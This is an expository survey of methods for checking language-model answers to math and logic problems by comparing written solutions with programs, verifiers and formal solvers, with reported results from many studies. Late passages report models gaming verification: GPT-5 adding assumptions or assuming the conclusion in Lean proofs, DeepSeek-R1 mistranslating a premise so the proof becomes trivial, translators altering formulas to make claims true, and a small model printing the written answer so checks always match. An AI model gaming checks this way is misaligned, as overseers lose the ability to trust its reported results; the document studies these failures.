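For GPT-4o, c is 0.862, a₁ is 0.667 and a₂ is 0.999. A safe answer gets a match 77.3% of the time, and an unsafe one only 0.48% of the time. The odds that the answer is safe start at about 6 to 1. Each match multiplies them by 160, and each written solution that ends in a different answer multiplies them by 0.23. Sampling stops when the probability reaches 0.975, or odds of 39 to 1.

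If one of three written solutions matches the program's answer, the odds are 6.25 × 160 × 0.23 × 0.23, or about 52 to 1 (a probability of 98.1%), and sampling stops. If only one of four matches, the odds drop to about 12 to 1 (92.2%), and sampling continues.

| Written solutions so far | Matches with the program's answer | Probability that the answer is safe | Stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.9% | yes |
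| 2 | 1 | 99.6% | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 98.1% | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 92.2% | no |
| 4 | 2 | 99.99% | yes |

The numbers differ for the other models. For DeepSeek-R1, which has an a₂ of 0.991, even one match in two written solutions gives only 94.9%, which is not enough. The formula also assumes that the written solutions are independent given whether the answer is safe. This is doubtful for repeated samples from one model, but it rarely matters here because a single early match is usually enough to stop.

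Since a₂ is so close to 1, one can also set it to 1. The formula then reduces to stopping at the first match between any written solution and any program, which requires no answer key. More cautious versions only accept a match that involves one of the two answers at temperature 0, or only a match between those two. Every version also stops sampling when one answer has a clear enough lead over the runner-up among all the samples, so the software can finish a question that suits only one format. This second test comes from an earlier method, adaptive consistency, which checks for a clear majority without distinguishing between formats.

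| Method | Accuracy | Samples per question |
|---|---|---|
| One written solution | 81.4% | 1 |
| Vote over written solutions | 84.6% | 40 |
| Adaptive consistency, written solutions only | 84.6% | 7.2 |
| Stop at any match between the formats | 85.4% | 4.3 |
| Stop at a match with one of the first two answers | 85.4% | 4.8 |
| Stop only if the first two answers match | 85.6% | 6.3 |
| Bayesian rule, any answer | 85.5% | 4.4 |
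| Bayesian rule, first two answers only | 85.5% | 5.2 |
| Best vote over both formats | 85.7% | 40 |

Stopping at any match takes 9.3 times fewer samples than a full vote. On average, 78.6% of the questions needed only two samples, one written solution and one program. Compared with adaptive consistency, which uses 7.2 samples, stopping at any match takes about 40% fewer and is 0.8 points more accurate. Running the programs adds little time, since each took 0.42 seconds on average and a typical question needed about two.

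Individual results vary around these averages. On GSM8K, GPT-4o was right 97.0% of the time when it stopped at the first match and 98.0% with a full vote over written solutions, a difference of five questions in 500.

### Safe answers and correct answers

Under a₂, an agreed answer counts as unsafe only if it is wrong and the full vote of 40 samples would have been right. An a₂ of 0.999 therefore does not mean that an agreed answer is almost certainly correct. Suppose that GPT-4o wrongly takes Ana's raise as a single one in both formats, and the first two answers are both $124,000. If most of the 40 samples would also have ended in $124,000, stopping after two counts as safe, because the other 38 samples would not have corrected the error.

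A model could therefore score a perfect a₂ while getting every question wrong. On FinQA, GPT-4o was right 72.8% of the time when it stopped at the first match and 73.0% with the joint vote over 40 samples. Stopping early barely changed accuracy, but more than a quarter of the answers were wrong either way. a₂ is the right measure for someone who wants to use fewer samples, but for someone deciding whether to believe an agreed answer, it leaves out the most important errors, which are misreadings that persist through all 40 samples. Such misreadings also accounted for most of the wrong agreements that Saparkhan and colleagues examined.

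The overall averages give only a rough idea of how often an agreed pair is right. With the first-match rule, 85.4% of all answers were correct, and 78.6% of questions ended after two samples. If every longer question had ended in a correct answer, the agreed pairs would have been right 81.4% of the time. If all the errors had fallen on the longer questions, the agreed pairs would have been right 100% of the time. The actual rate is between these two figures and probably closer to 100%, since questions on which the first two answers differ tend to be harder.

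### Does the second format matter?

To test whether any two matching answers would work as well, the group also tried stopping when the first two written solutions agreed, and stopping when the first two programs agreed. Both variants were clearly less accurate than stopping when a written solution matched a program, and they needed more samples. They were also less accurate than a full vote in their own format, so stopping early lost correct answers that further samples would have recovered. Stopping when the first written solution matched the first program was only 0.1 points less accurate than the best mixed vote.

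This result is good evidence that written solutions and programs contain somewhat different mistakes. Two written solutions often follow the same steps in slightly different words, so they can repeat the same mistake. A program is less likely to repeat it. However, the comparison doesn't separate slips from misreadings, and a difference in slips alone could produce the result.

In another test, the group alternated between the two formats but ignored whether matching answers came from the same format or different ones, and stopped only when one answer had a clear majority. Accuracy was similar to that of the match-based rules, but each question took an average of 8.2 samples instead of 4.3. So most of the accuracy gain comes from using both kinds of solution, and checking for matches between them mainly saves samples.

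### A small model on which the simplest rule failed

The results were less favourable for a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. On MATH, it solved 35.6% of the problems with a single written solution and 19.2% with a single program. It still did slightly better by stopping at the first match (47.6%) than by taking a full vote over written solutions (46.6%).

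Saparkhan and colleagues then trained the model to write better programs. They had it convert written solutions from the training set into code, kept the 2,790 programs that gave the correct answer, and trained it further on both those programs and the written solutions. Single programs now solved 32.4% of the problems, and the joint vote over both formats solved 52.8%. But the first-match rule solved 49.8%, less than the 51.4% solved by a vote over written solutions alone. The Bayesian rule restricted to the first two answers did slightly better than that vote, at 51.6%, and took 11.8 samples on average.

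Part of the explanation is that both formats have low accuracy, with 36.4% of written solutions and 32.4% of programs right. If their errors are independent and two wrong answers have a one-in-ten chance of matching, a matching pair is right only 73% of the time. The simplest rule, which accepts the first match, also becomes less reliable the longer it runs, because five solutions in each format give 25 pairs that could match by accident. The Bayesian rule also counts the solutions that failed to match, so it gives less weight to a late match.

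Low accuracy cannot fully explain the loss under the first-match rule, because the untrained model was even less accurate and did not lose accuracy with that rule. Training may have made the model's programs more like its written solutions, since it learned to program from written solutions converted into code. The experiment did not test this, but if so, teaching a model to translate its written reasoning into code can improve its programs while making them less useful for checking its written answers.

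### Stronger models

All five main models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and none is among today's frontier models. Dong and colleagues tested two somewhat newer models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but only by comparing programs with other programs on programming problems. They left both out of their small test on GSM8K because the strongest models already solve nearly all of it. It is therefore unknown whether a match between a written solution and a program still adds useful evidence for a 2026 frontier model, and finding out would take harder problems than most of these benchmarks contain. Stronger models probably make fewer arithmetic and coding slips, so the comparison would reveal fewer errors. Unless their misreadings of problems decline as quickly, a larger share of their remaining errors will pass the check.

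## Turning the written solution into a program to check it

A program written separately from the solution can disagree with a correct written answer because the model programs badly. The alternative is to have the same model, or a second one, translate the finished solution into code. Software then runs the code and keeps the written solution only if the output matches its answer.

Suppose the model works out Ana's three salaries correctly but adds them up to $116,000. A faithful translation looks like this:

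```
year_1 = 40000
year_2 = year_1 + 2000
year_3 = year_2 + 2000
print(year_1 + year_2 + year_3)
```

The program repeats the steps of the written solution, but Python redoes the arithmetic. It prints 126000, which doesn't match the written answer, so the software discards the solution.

Now suppose the model reads the question correctly but takes a bad shortcut and multiplies the third year's salary by three. The translated program contains the same shortcut, so it prints 132000 and confirms the wrong answer. If the model had to write a program from the question alone, it would have to plan the solution again and might well avoid the shortcut.

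| Error in the written solution | Its answer | Translated program | Separate program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the salaries wrongly | $116,000 | 126000, rejects | 126000, rejects |
| Multiplies the last salary by three | $132,000 | 132000, accepts | rejects if the new plan is sound |
| Takes the raise as a single one | $124,000 | 124000, accepts | rejects only if the model reads the question differently this time |

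So a translated program mainly checks arithmetic. But translating a solution is usually easier for a model than finding one.

### Filtering solutions before a vote

*Not All Votes Count!* (Toh, Ghosal and Poria, 2024) introduced PROVE, a method that combines majority voting with programs translated from the written solutions. A model answers each question 16 times with some randomness, each time writing a plan and then carrying it out in words. A translator model turns each plan and solution into a Python program, and an interpreter runs it. PROVE discards every solution whose answer differs from its program's output and takes a majority vote among the rest. If no solution passes, it takes the vote over all 16.

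They tested 13 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on eight sets of math problems. They used Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, as the translator for seven of the sets. They used the much stronger GPT-4o for the eighth, MATH-500, which is a selection of 500 competition problems. The table compares the filtered vote with the best vote without a filter.

| Model that wrote the solutions | GSM8K, no filter | GSM8K, filter | MATH-500, no filter | MATH-500, filter |
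|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.3% | 59.5% | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.4% | 68.1% | 8.0% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.1% | 73.0% | 38.0% | 44.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.5% | 83.2% | 21.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.7% | 92.4% | 64.0% | 67.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 92.2% | 93.1% | 54.0% | 57.8% |

The largest gain on GSM8K was 18.2 points, for Llama 2 7B. The abstract gives the largest gain on MATH-500 as 8%, but the results show a gain of 9.4 points for Llama 2 13B. No model lost accuracy on any of the eight sets, but several gained nothing on the easiest ones.

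Toh and colleagues suggest that weak models gain most because they make more errors such as miscalculations. But Phi-3-mini, which translated their solutions, was also much better at math than they were. It got 86.4% of GSM8K right with a single written solution, so anyone who had it would have done better to ask it directly than to use it to check Llama 2 7B. Only Phi-3-mini translated its own solutions, and it gained between 0 and 0.9 points on the seven sets where it did. It had few errors left to remove on those sets, and other models that already scored about 92% on GSM8K gained equally little. The experiment therefore can't show how much a weak model would gain from checking itself.

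The choice of translator changed accuracy by up to four points. When Llama 3 8B replaced Phi-3-mini as the translator for Mistral 7B, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 83.2% to 80.3%, while Llama 3.1 8B was slightly better than Phi-3-mini for all three models tested. The prompt for the written solution had little effect, as asking for a plan first was less than one point better than simply asking the question. With only four solutions per question, the filter still raised accuracy by 10.5 points for Llama 2 7B and 5.4 for Mistral 7B.

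### Which errors pass the filter

To test the filter, the same group translated 5,000 solutions whose correctness they knew. The filter passed 97.3% of the correct solutions and 33.9% of the wrong ones. At these rates, if half of a model's solutions are correct, about 74% of those that pass will be correct. To win a vote after filtering, a wrong answer therefore needs, on average, almost three times as many solutions before filtering as the correct answer.

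That average combines very different cases. The filter should remove nearly all the votes for a wrong total caused by bad addition, but very few of the votes for one caused by a misreading. Suppose seven of 16 solutions to Ana's question end in $116,000 because of the same addition error, five misread the raise as happening only once and end in $124,000, and four are correct. Without the filter, $116,000 wins. The filter removes those seven solutions, and $124,000 wins by five votes to four.

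Toh and colleagues examined 50 GSM8K questions that Llama 3.2 1B got wrong both with and without the filter. Without the filter, the winning answer came from a calculation error in 20% of cases, a missing step in 12% and a misunderstanding in 68%. With it, the shares were 0%, 18% and 82%. So on the ten questions where a calculation error had won the vote without the filter, the filter removed that answer, but another wrong answer won instead. "Misunderstanding" probably covers more than misreading the question, since a model can also confuse two quantities halfway through a solution.

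A model that translates a written solution into a program can copy the solution's mistakes. One MATH-500 problem asks in how many ways seven people can sit around a table if no two of Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit next to each other. Phi-3-mini started with all 720 seatings and subtracted the 144 in which the three sit together as a block, which left 576. It did not subtract the seatings in which only two of them are neighbours. GPT-4o turned these steps into Python, and the program also returned 576. The correct answer is 144, because the other four people can sit in 6 ways and the three can then take separate gaps between them in 24 ways. Phi-3-mini may have misread "no two" as "not all three", or it may have read the question correctly and planned badly, but the translated program repeats the mistake in either case.

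### Repaired and broken translations

Translators don't always copy this faithfully. Sometimes the code silently repairs a faulty solution, which means that the program takes a correct step where the written solution took a wrong one. In one of the examples from GSM8K, the written solution counts three zebras where there are four, and the translated program uses four. In an example from MATH, Phi-3-mini had to find the smallest value of

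$$\frac{(x+5)(x+2)}{x+1}$$

for positive x. It got the derivative wrong, concluded that the expression has no turning point, and answered 10. GPT-4o's program left the derivative to SymPy, a Python library for algebra, which is exactly the kind of recalculation that translation is meant to provide. But the program then also examined the turning points, a step that the written solution had skipped because it had found none. The true minimum is 9, at x = 1.

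Such repairs usually help a filter, because the program prints the right answer and the wrong written solution fails the check. But the translator has then solved part of the problem itself, so the check works partly like a separate program and depends on how good the translator is at math. Some of the large gains for weak models may have come from this.

Silent repair does harm when a written solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step. Suppose the solution gives Ana's third salary as $43,000 but still states a total of $126,000. A faithful program would print 125000 and reveal the inconsistency. If the translator corrects the salary to 44000, the answers match and the faulty solution passes the check. This is a problem if a student is meant to learn from the steps, though it matters little to someone who only wants the total.

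The opposite error is a broken translation, where a correct written solution is turned into faulty code. If the translator turns Ana's three years into a loop that runs only twice, the program prints 82000 and the software discards a correct solution. This happened to at most 2.7% of the correct solutions in the test of 5,000. Phi-3-mini got 15.6% of GSM8K wrong when it wrote a single program from the question alone. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because questions that already have a correct written solution tend to be easier, but the difference may help explain why a program written from the question alone rejects more correct solutions.

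Translation loses more correct solutions on harder problems. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LLM Reasoning Through Scaling Inference Computation with Collaborative Verification*, drew 64 solutions per problem from Llama 3 70B. At least one of the 64 was correct for 87% of MATH-500 problems before filtering, but only 76% after. On GSM8K, which is easier, the same figure fell by less than one point. Some of the lost solutions may have reached the right answer for wrong reasons, but once the filter has discarded every correct solution to a problem, none is left to choose in a later step.

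### Adding a trained verifier

Liang and colleagues used translation as the first of two checks. The second was a verifier, a language model trained to score written solutions. They collected about 160,000 correct and 101,000 incorrect solutions to the training questions of GSM8K and MATH, and trained the verifier to assign higher probability to correct solutions than to incorrect ones for the same question. The probability it assigns to a new solution is that solution's score. The verifier requires an answer key only for training.

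The two checks were meant to catch different errors. According to Liang and colleagues, the verifier detects wrong operators, numbers and methods but often misses calculation errors, which an interpreter exposes. They also expected logical errors to make the translated program crash. Some logical errors do, such as using a quantity that was never calculated, but Ana's shortcut of three times $44,000 runs normally. The verifier has a better chance of catching such errors, and even misreadings, because it scores the solution together with the question. The published results don't separate misreadings from other errors, so they don't show whether the verifier catches misreadings.

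A DeepSeek model translated the solutions into programs. In a test on 50,000 correct and 50,000 incorrect solutions, 90.1% of the correct ones and 20.3% of the incorrect ones passed, both smaller shares than with PROVE's filter. The verifier then picked the highest-scoring solution that passed.

| Model and benchmark | Majority vote | Vote after filter | Verifier alone | Verifier after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
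| Gemma 7B, GSM8K | 57.6% | 71.1% | 75.1% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 95.2% | 95.5% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 7B, MATH-500 | 23.8% | 35.8% | 32.8% | 39.2% |
| Phi-3 14B, MATH-500 | 46.0% | 48.2% | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH-500 | 59.2% | 61.2% | 56.8% | 60.8% |

For Gemma 7B, each check found errors that the other missed, and combining them gave the highest accuracy. For Phi-3 14B, the filter slightly reduced the verifier's accuracy. For Llama 3 70B on MATH-500, the verifier alone did worse than a simple vote. That model's best result, 62.8%, came from a vote among the filtered solutions, weighted by the verifier's scores.

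Liang and colleagues also compared translation with a method in which the same DeepSeek model wrote code from the question alone, and they discarded all written solutions that didn't match the code's result. This method gave lower average accuracy than translation on both benchmarks. That is evidence that translation works better as a filter for many samples, but not that it is better at judging a single solution. If the coding model writes only one program per question, every surviving solution has that program's answer, so the final accuracy depends almost entirely on how well the coding model solves the question.

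### Later work with small models

In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) kept the two-stage design and examined when it is needed, asking whether small models can check their own solutions. They first had two versions of Llama verify sums of three-digit numbers. The 1-billion-parameter version became much less accurate as the sums got longer, while the 3-billion-parameter version remained stable. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of its disadvantage. In the full method, a small model writes code to check the calculations in each solution, then scores the solutions that pass. A larger model supplies training examples for both tasks. With this method and many samples, Llama 3.2 1B did better on MATH than Llama 3.1 8B.

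Kang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. To judge reliably whether a + b = c for numbers below M, a model without a calculator must store an amount of information that grows at least in proportion to M³. A model with a tool that does the addition doesn't need to store any. But the proof assumes that the model always uses the tool correctly, so it doesn't cover repaired or broken translations.

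In practice, small translators make many such errors. Liao and colleagues, who used translation inside a training loop in 2026, had a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters check a same-sized math model's solutions to competition problems. It passed only 51.5% of the correct solutions, and only 39.4% of the solutions it passed were correct. About 21% of all the solutions were correct, so passing was still useful evidence. Because the check was unreliable, they gave extra votes to solutions that passed and kept those that failed, which worked better than discarding the failed ones.

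Their prompt also differs from PROVE's. It instructs the translator not to assume that the written solution is correct, to recompute the answer from the question if possible, and to use the solution only as a hint. A program written this way falls between a translation of the solution and a program written independently. It can expose a faulty plan, but a translator given an explanation of why Ana earns $124,000 may still repeat the misreading. A model with 0.5 billion parameters often did not follow the instructions at all. Some of its programs failed to run, and others contained only a few comments and a line that printed the written solution's answer, so the two answers always matched.

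## Comparing a written solution with a formal solver

A formal solver takes over both planning and computing the solution. If a model answers a logic question in words and also translates it into formulas for a solver, the two answers share only the model's reading of the question. An error in the written deduction cannot affect the solver's answer, but the translation can introduce new errors.

### From sentences to a verdict

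In LINC, the system that Olausson and colleagues built around Prover9, the language model writes a formula for each premise and for the conclusion. Prover9 then returns "true" if it can prove the conclusion from the premises, "false" if it can prove the negation, and "uncertain" if it can prove neither. The model translates every question ten times with some randomness, and LINC uses the most frequent verdict as its answer.

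In one question, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, anyone who gains knowledge becomes smarter, and Harry has read the book *Walden*. Is Harry smarter than before? GPT-4's translation amounts to this:

```
for all x, y:  Person(x) and Reads(x, y) and Book(y) -> Gains(x, Knowledge)
for all x:     Gains(x, Knowledge) -> Smarter(x)
Reads(Harry, Walden)
conclusion:    Smarter(Harry)
```

The correct verdict is "true", but Prover9 returned "uncertain". The first rule applies only to persons and books, and GPT-4 left out the formulas `Person(Harry)` and `Book(Walden)`. With them, the proof would take two steps. The question calls *Walden* a book but leaves readers to assume that Harry is a person. GPT-4 very probably interpreted the question correctly and made the error when translating it into formulas.

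*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) explains why such gaps are hard to avoid. Whether a formula is correct depends on the vocabulary, the intended meanings of its symbols, and a background theory. The background theory should include facts like `Person(Harry)`, but a model that translates one sentence at a time easily leaves them out.

A translation can also lose information by combining several facts into one symbol. GPT-4 translated the statement that Heinrich Schmidt was a Nazi German politician using the single symbol `NaziGermanPolitician`. Prover9 treats a symbol only as a name, so it could not conclude that Schmidt was German. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) reports the same problem with `CuteDog` and `Dog`. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) describes an even smaller slip,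 in which a model writes `like` in one formula and `likes` in another, and the solver treats them as unrelated.

In first-order logic, removing a premise never makes a new conclusion provable. If the model leaves out a fact when translating the problem, the solver's answer can therefore change from "true" or "false" to "uncertain", but not from "true" to "false". Other translation mistakes are more dangerous because they let the solver prove conclusions that don't follow from the original text. For example, if a rule gives a raise only to full-time employees and the model drops that condition, the solver can prove that part-time employees get a raise too. An invented premise can have the same effect, and premises that contradict each other allow the solver to prove anything.

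### GPT-4 on 182 questions

Olausson and colleagues compared LINC with written solutions on FOLIO, a collection of logic questions that experts wrote in everyday English. They removed 22 faulty questions from a set of 204, leaving 182. GPT-4 answered 75.3% correctly with written solutions and 72.5% with the solver, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The two methods made different kinds of errors. When the solver returned "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for the written solutions. But it correctly answered only 60% of the questions whose answer was "true" or "false", compared with 75% for the written solutions. The solver returned "uncertain" on 57% of all questions, and these figures imply that about 60% of those verdicts were correct. Agreement between the two methods on "true" or "false" is therefore better evidence than agreement on "uncertain",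 which the solver may return only because the translation lost a fact.

The solver also avoids some mistakes that are typical of written reasoning. In one question, students with an F1 visa must apply for a certain work permission, and Mike must apply for it. Reasoning in words, GPT-4 concluded that Mike has an F1 visa, although other students might have to apply too under this rule. A solver cannot reverse a rule this way. In other cases, GPT-4 wrote that there was no evidence for a conclusion and then called it false instead of uncertain.

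The solver works very well when the text is easy to translate into formulas. GPT-4 with LINC scored 98.3% on ProofWriter, a collection of short computer-generated sentences, 26 points more than with written solutions. The lower score on FOLIO thus comes mostly from the difficulty of translating natural English into formulas.

### How often both methods fail

The published counts for FOLIO make it possible to test whether the two methods fail independently.

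| | Solver right | Solver wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written solution right | 108 | 29 |
| Written solution wrong | 24 | 21 |

The written solutions failed on 45 questions and the solver on 50. If the failures were independent, both would fail on

$$\frac{45 \times 50}{182} \approx 12$$

questions. They failed together on 21. Chance would produce so large an excess less than once in a hundred times, although the questions are not entirely separate, since several can share the same premises.

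Olausson and colleagues examined the 21 questions that both methods failed and judged 16 of them to be ambiguous or misspecified. Among the remaining 166 questions, the written solutions fail on 29 and the solver on 34. If the failures were independent, both methods would fail on about six of the same questions, and they do so on five. On this count the two methods look independent, and Olausson and colleagues call them complementary.

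However, they looked for flawed questions only among the joint failures. Removing questions only from that group makes any two methods look more independent than they are. If a third of the questions that only one method failed were also flawed, removing them too would lower the expected number of joint failures to between three and four, slightly below the five that remain. Removing flawed questions that both methods got right would raise the expected number again, so the counts don't show whether the two methods fail independently.

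Six of the 16 flawed questions had a wrong official answer, so a "failure" on one of them may be a correct answer. Without those six, both methods failed on 15 questions, compared with about ten expected if their failures were independent. The other ten flawed questions were ambiguous or badly worded. One premise, for example, states that Ben is "either from The Simpsons or funny", which may or may not allow both. GPT-4 may misread such a question in the same way in its written solution and its formulas. People who use language models ask ambiguous questions too, so leaving these ten out removes some of the cases that an agreement check most needs to handle.

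The written solution and the solver failed for different reasons on the five well-formed questions that both got wrong. The written reasoning failed every time because the chain of deductions was long and convoluted. For the solver, one translation used unrelated symbols for "does not live at home" and the negation of "lives at home", another omitted that Rose and Jerry are human, and a third mistranslated the conclusion. On the last two questions, none of the ten translations followed the solver's syntax, so it returned no verdict. Olausson and colleagues did not attribute any of the five failures to a shared misreading, but five questions is a very small sample.

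### The same wrong verdict

When two methods both get a question wrong, an agreement check misses the error only if they give the same verdict. To measure how often errors match, Olausson and colleagues divided the number of questions on which two methods gave the same wrong verdict by the number that at least one of them got wrong. The result was 0.14 to 0.22 when they compared LINC with each of three other methods, and 0.52 to 0.56 when they compared those three with one another.

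GPT-4 produced the final answer itself in the other three methods. It answered directly in one, reasoned in words in another, and in the third wrote logical formulas and evaluated them without a solver. The third method's errors were much more like those of the other two than LINC's. Writing formulas evidently does little to change the errors unless a solver processes the formulas, just as writing Python did little for accuracy without an interpreter.

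LINC, the written solutions, or both failed on 74 of the 182 questions. A score of 0.14 to 0.22 means that they gave the same wrong verdict on about 10 to 16 of those. Both were right on the other 108, so they agreed on roughly 118 to 124 questions, and the shared verdict was right 87% to 92% of the time. Accepting only shared verdicts is therefore more accurate than using written solutions alone, which were right 75.3% of the time, but it leaves about a third of the questions without an accepted answer.

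These scores don't prove that GPT-4 read the questions differently in the two formats, because the errors would differ even if it read them the same way. The solver tends to return "uncertain" because the translation loses facts, while GPT-4 tends to answer "true" or "false" too readily in its written solutions.

### Swapping the nouns

A solver's verdict does not depend on what words mean or whether a sentence is plausible. Bansal and colleagues tested this advantage with 81 FOLIO questions in two versions. In one version, they replaced key nouns with implausible words, as if "every employee gets a raise" became "every umbrella gets a raise". The logic stayed the same, so the correct verdict did too.

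| Model | Written, original | Written, swapped | Solver, original | Solver, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 61.7% | 60.5% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 72.8% | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.6% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.9% | 90.1% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

The written solutions of two models lost 20 to 26 points, while no solver result changed by more than five. The solver is therefore unlikely to repeat an error that a written solution makes because the conclusion sounds plausible. But the written solutions were more accurate in every row, even with swapped nouns. For models of this size, a disagreement more often comes from a bad translation than from a bad written solution.

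Asking the model to explain each translation step in words before writing the formula raised accuracy on the full FOLIO set by 1 to 10 points for all five models. Accuracy was still lower than with written solutions. The explanations may also make the formulas less independent of the written reasoning, but the experiment did not measure this.

When Prover9 could not process a formula, Bansal and colleagues also tried giving the model the error message and letting it try again up to three times. More formulas then ran, but accuracy fell because the repaired formulas more often had the wrong meaning. Pan and colleagues had found the same with Logic-LM in 2023. A missing verdict does less harm to an agreement check than a wrong one, as with programs that crash.

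### Words, code and truth tables

A model can also imitate formal methods without a solver. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason via Mixture-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, had models answer each logic question in words, in Python-style code and with a truth table. The model wrote the code as a structured description of the problem, then stated the answer itself without running the code.

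A truth table lists the possible combinations of facts and crosses out those that violate a premise. Suppose the premises are that Ana gets a raise if she is an employee, and that she is an employee. Only one of the four combinations remains, and in it Ana gets a raise, so the verdict is "true". Without the second premise, three combinations remain and Ana gets a raise in two of them, so the verdict is "uncertain". Truth tables can help where reasoning in words is weak. Zheng and colleagues traced about two thirds of the errors in such reasoning to overlooked cases and reversed rules.

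With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, exactly one of the three formats gave the correct answer on 35.8% of ProofWriter questions and 16.7% of FOLIO questions. Part of this is luck, since three methods guessing at random among three verdicts would produce exactly one correct answer on 44% of questions. The figures still suggest that the formats complement each other, but there is better evidence. Samples from a mix of formats included a correct answer more often than the same number of samples from a single format.

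Zheng and colleagues then trained each model on its own solutions in all three formats. They kept only solutions that ended in the correct answer, so the training needed an answer key. After training, a vote among the three formats was 1.2 to 2.6 points more accurate than the best single format. The gain is small compared with 35.8% and 16.7% because the vote is rarely correct when only one format is. If the two wrong answers match, the vote selects that answer, and if all three answers differ, the method picks one at random.

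### Proving a proposed answer

*Don't Trust* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024) checked written solutions to math problems using Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs. Google's Minerva models first wrote 64 solutions to each problem. Isabelle can prove a claim but not answer a question, so a language model turned the problem and each proposed answer into a formal claim. The language model then outlined a proof based on the written solution, and automated provers tried to fill in the missing steps. The method chose the most common answer among the proven solutions, or among all the solutions if no proof succeeded.

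One problem is to find the positive solutions of x² − 4 = 0. The correct claim is that a number is positive and satisfies the equation if and only if it equals 2. If a written solution gives ±2, Isabelle can't prove the resulting claim, because −2 isn't positive. But if the translation omits "positive", Isabelle can prove the claim for the wrong answer ±2 and can't prove the one for the correct answer 2.

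Zhou and colleagues added two filters against such mistakes. The first detects contradictory assumptions, such as x > 0 together with x < 0, by replacing the claim with a plain falsehood. If a prover can still prove it, the assumptions contradict each other and the software discards the translation. To catch other mistakes, the second filter prompts the language model to check whether the formal claim matches the original problem. Zhou and colleagues note that this filter rejects some good translations and misses some bad ones. With both filters, the method beat majority voting by more than 12% on GSM8K.

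The check can expose some misreadings. If a written solution gives Ana's earnings over three years as $124,000 but the translator correctly writes a raise for every year, Isabelle cannot prove the claim. But the translator's input includes the proposed answer, and Zhou and colleagues observed that models sometimes change a formula to make a claim true. A translator given $124,000 may therefore be more likely to write the single raise that produces it.

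### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

A solver can reject a formula with a missing bracket, but it cannot check whether a formula means the same as the original sentence. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) therefore measures separately how often translations run and how often those that run give the correct answer. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how far a translation that runs can be from the original meaning, using the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One faulty version in Lean, another program that checks proofs, swaps "there is" and "for every", so it states only that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true, because one can choose the same point. Lean accepts the statement and its proof, although the proof does not establish the theorem.

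*FaithformBench* (2026) sorts translation failures by their effect. A translation can turn a valid step into a false formula, silently repair an invalid step (as translations into Python sometimes do), or change a step's meaning without doing either.

Recent papers report many formal translations that have valid syntax but are wrong. In *FOL-Proof* (2026), 1,712 of 3,000 translations by language models had valid syntax, and 692 of those (about 40%) matched the reference. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested legal reasoning by having models write Python code for a solver, with three chances to fix errors. All of Claude's code was usable, but 25.5% of its verdicts were wrong. For GPT, 6.1% of the code was unusable and 39.7% of the verdicts were wrong. These rates depend heavily on the model and the material, so neither result gives a general error rate for formal translation.

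Stronger models do better on FOLIO. For *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 write formulas and proofs in Lean for 203 FOLIO questions and 100 from another collection. When the models wrote both in one pass and chose the verdict freely, 85% to 87% of their FOLIO verdicts were correct. Across the two collections, their "true" and "false" verdicts were correct 94% to 98% of the time. Kim and colleagues found no systematic attempt to obtain proofs by distorting the formulas. When a proof failed, the models usually reported "uncertain".

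When the model had to write the formulas first and then prove the conclusion without changing them, the accuracy of its "true" and "false" verdicts fell to between 70% and 91%. GPT-5 added assumptions during the proof in 107 runs, and in 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, it assumed the conclusion. Software can detect added assumptions by comparing the formulas before and after the proof.

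DeepSeek-R1's errors were harder to detect because they occurred during translation. In one question, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion to check is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The conclusion follows only if one knows that those Games were in Tokyo. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its preliminary reasoning included the observation that this would make the proof trivial. The verdict, "true", was correct, and a written solution would probably have given the same answer, but the proof added no evidence. When a model reasons in words before it writes formulas, the solver may only be confirming a conclusion the model has already reached.

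Kim and colleagues also asked the models to prove each conclusion true and, in a separate run, to prove it false. Both proofs can succeed only if the premises contradict each other or the two translations differ. This test needs no answer key, but it cannot catch a misreading that the model repeats in both runs. On FOLIO, both proofs succeeded for 7 to 11 questions for each combination of model and prompt. That fell to 0 to 4 after Kim and colleagues removed questions with faulty premises or labels.

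Asking another language model to judge the translation is not reliable either. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the formulas faithful in 95 of 124 cases where a one-pass proof had given a wrong "true" or "false". A valid proof from faithful formulas cannot give a wrong verdict, so in those 95 cases either the question or its official answer was faulty, or the judge missed an error. In one case it missed that DeepSeek-R1 had translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. The two judges in *FOL-Proof* accepted over 96% of the correct translations but rejected only 4.8% and 10.5% of the incorrect ones. In 2023, Olausson and colleagues suggested having models translate formulas back into English and compare the result with the original. In *FOL-Proof*, such round-trip checks rejected almost all translations, including correct ones.

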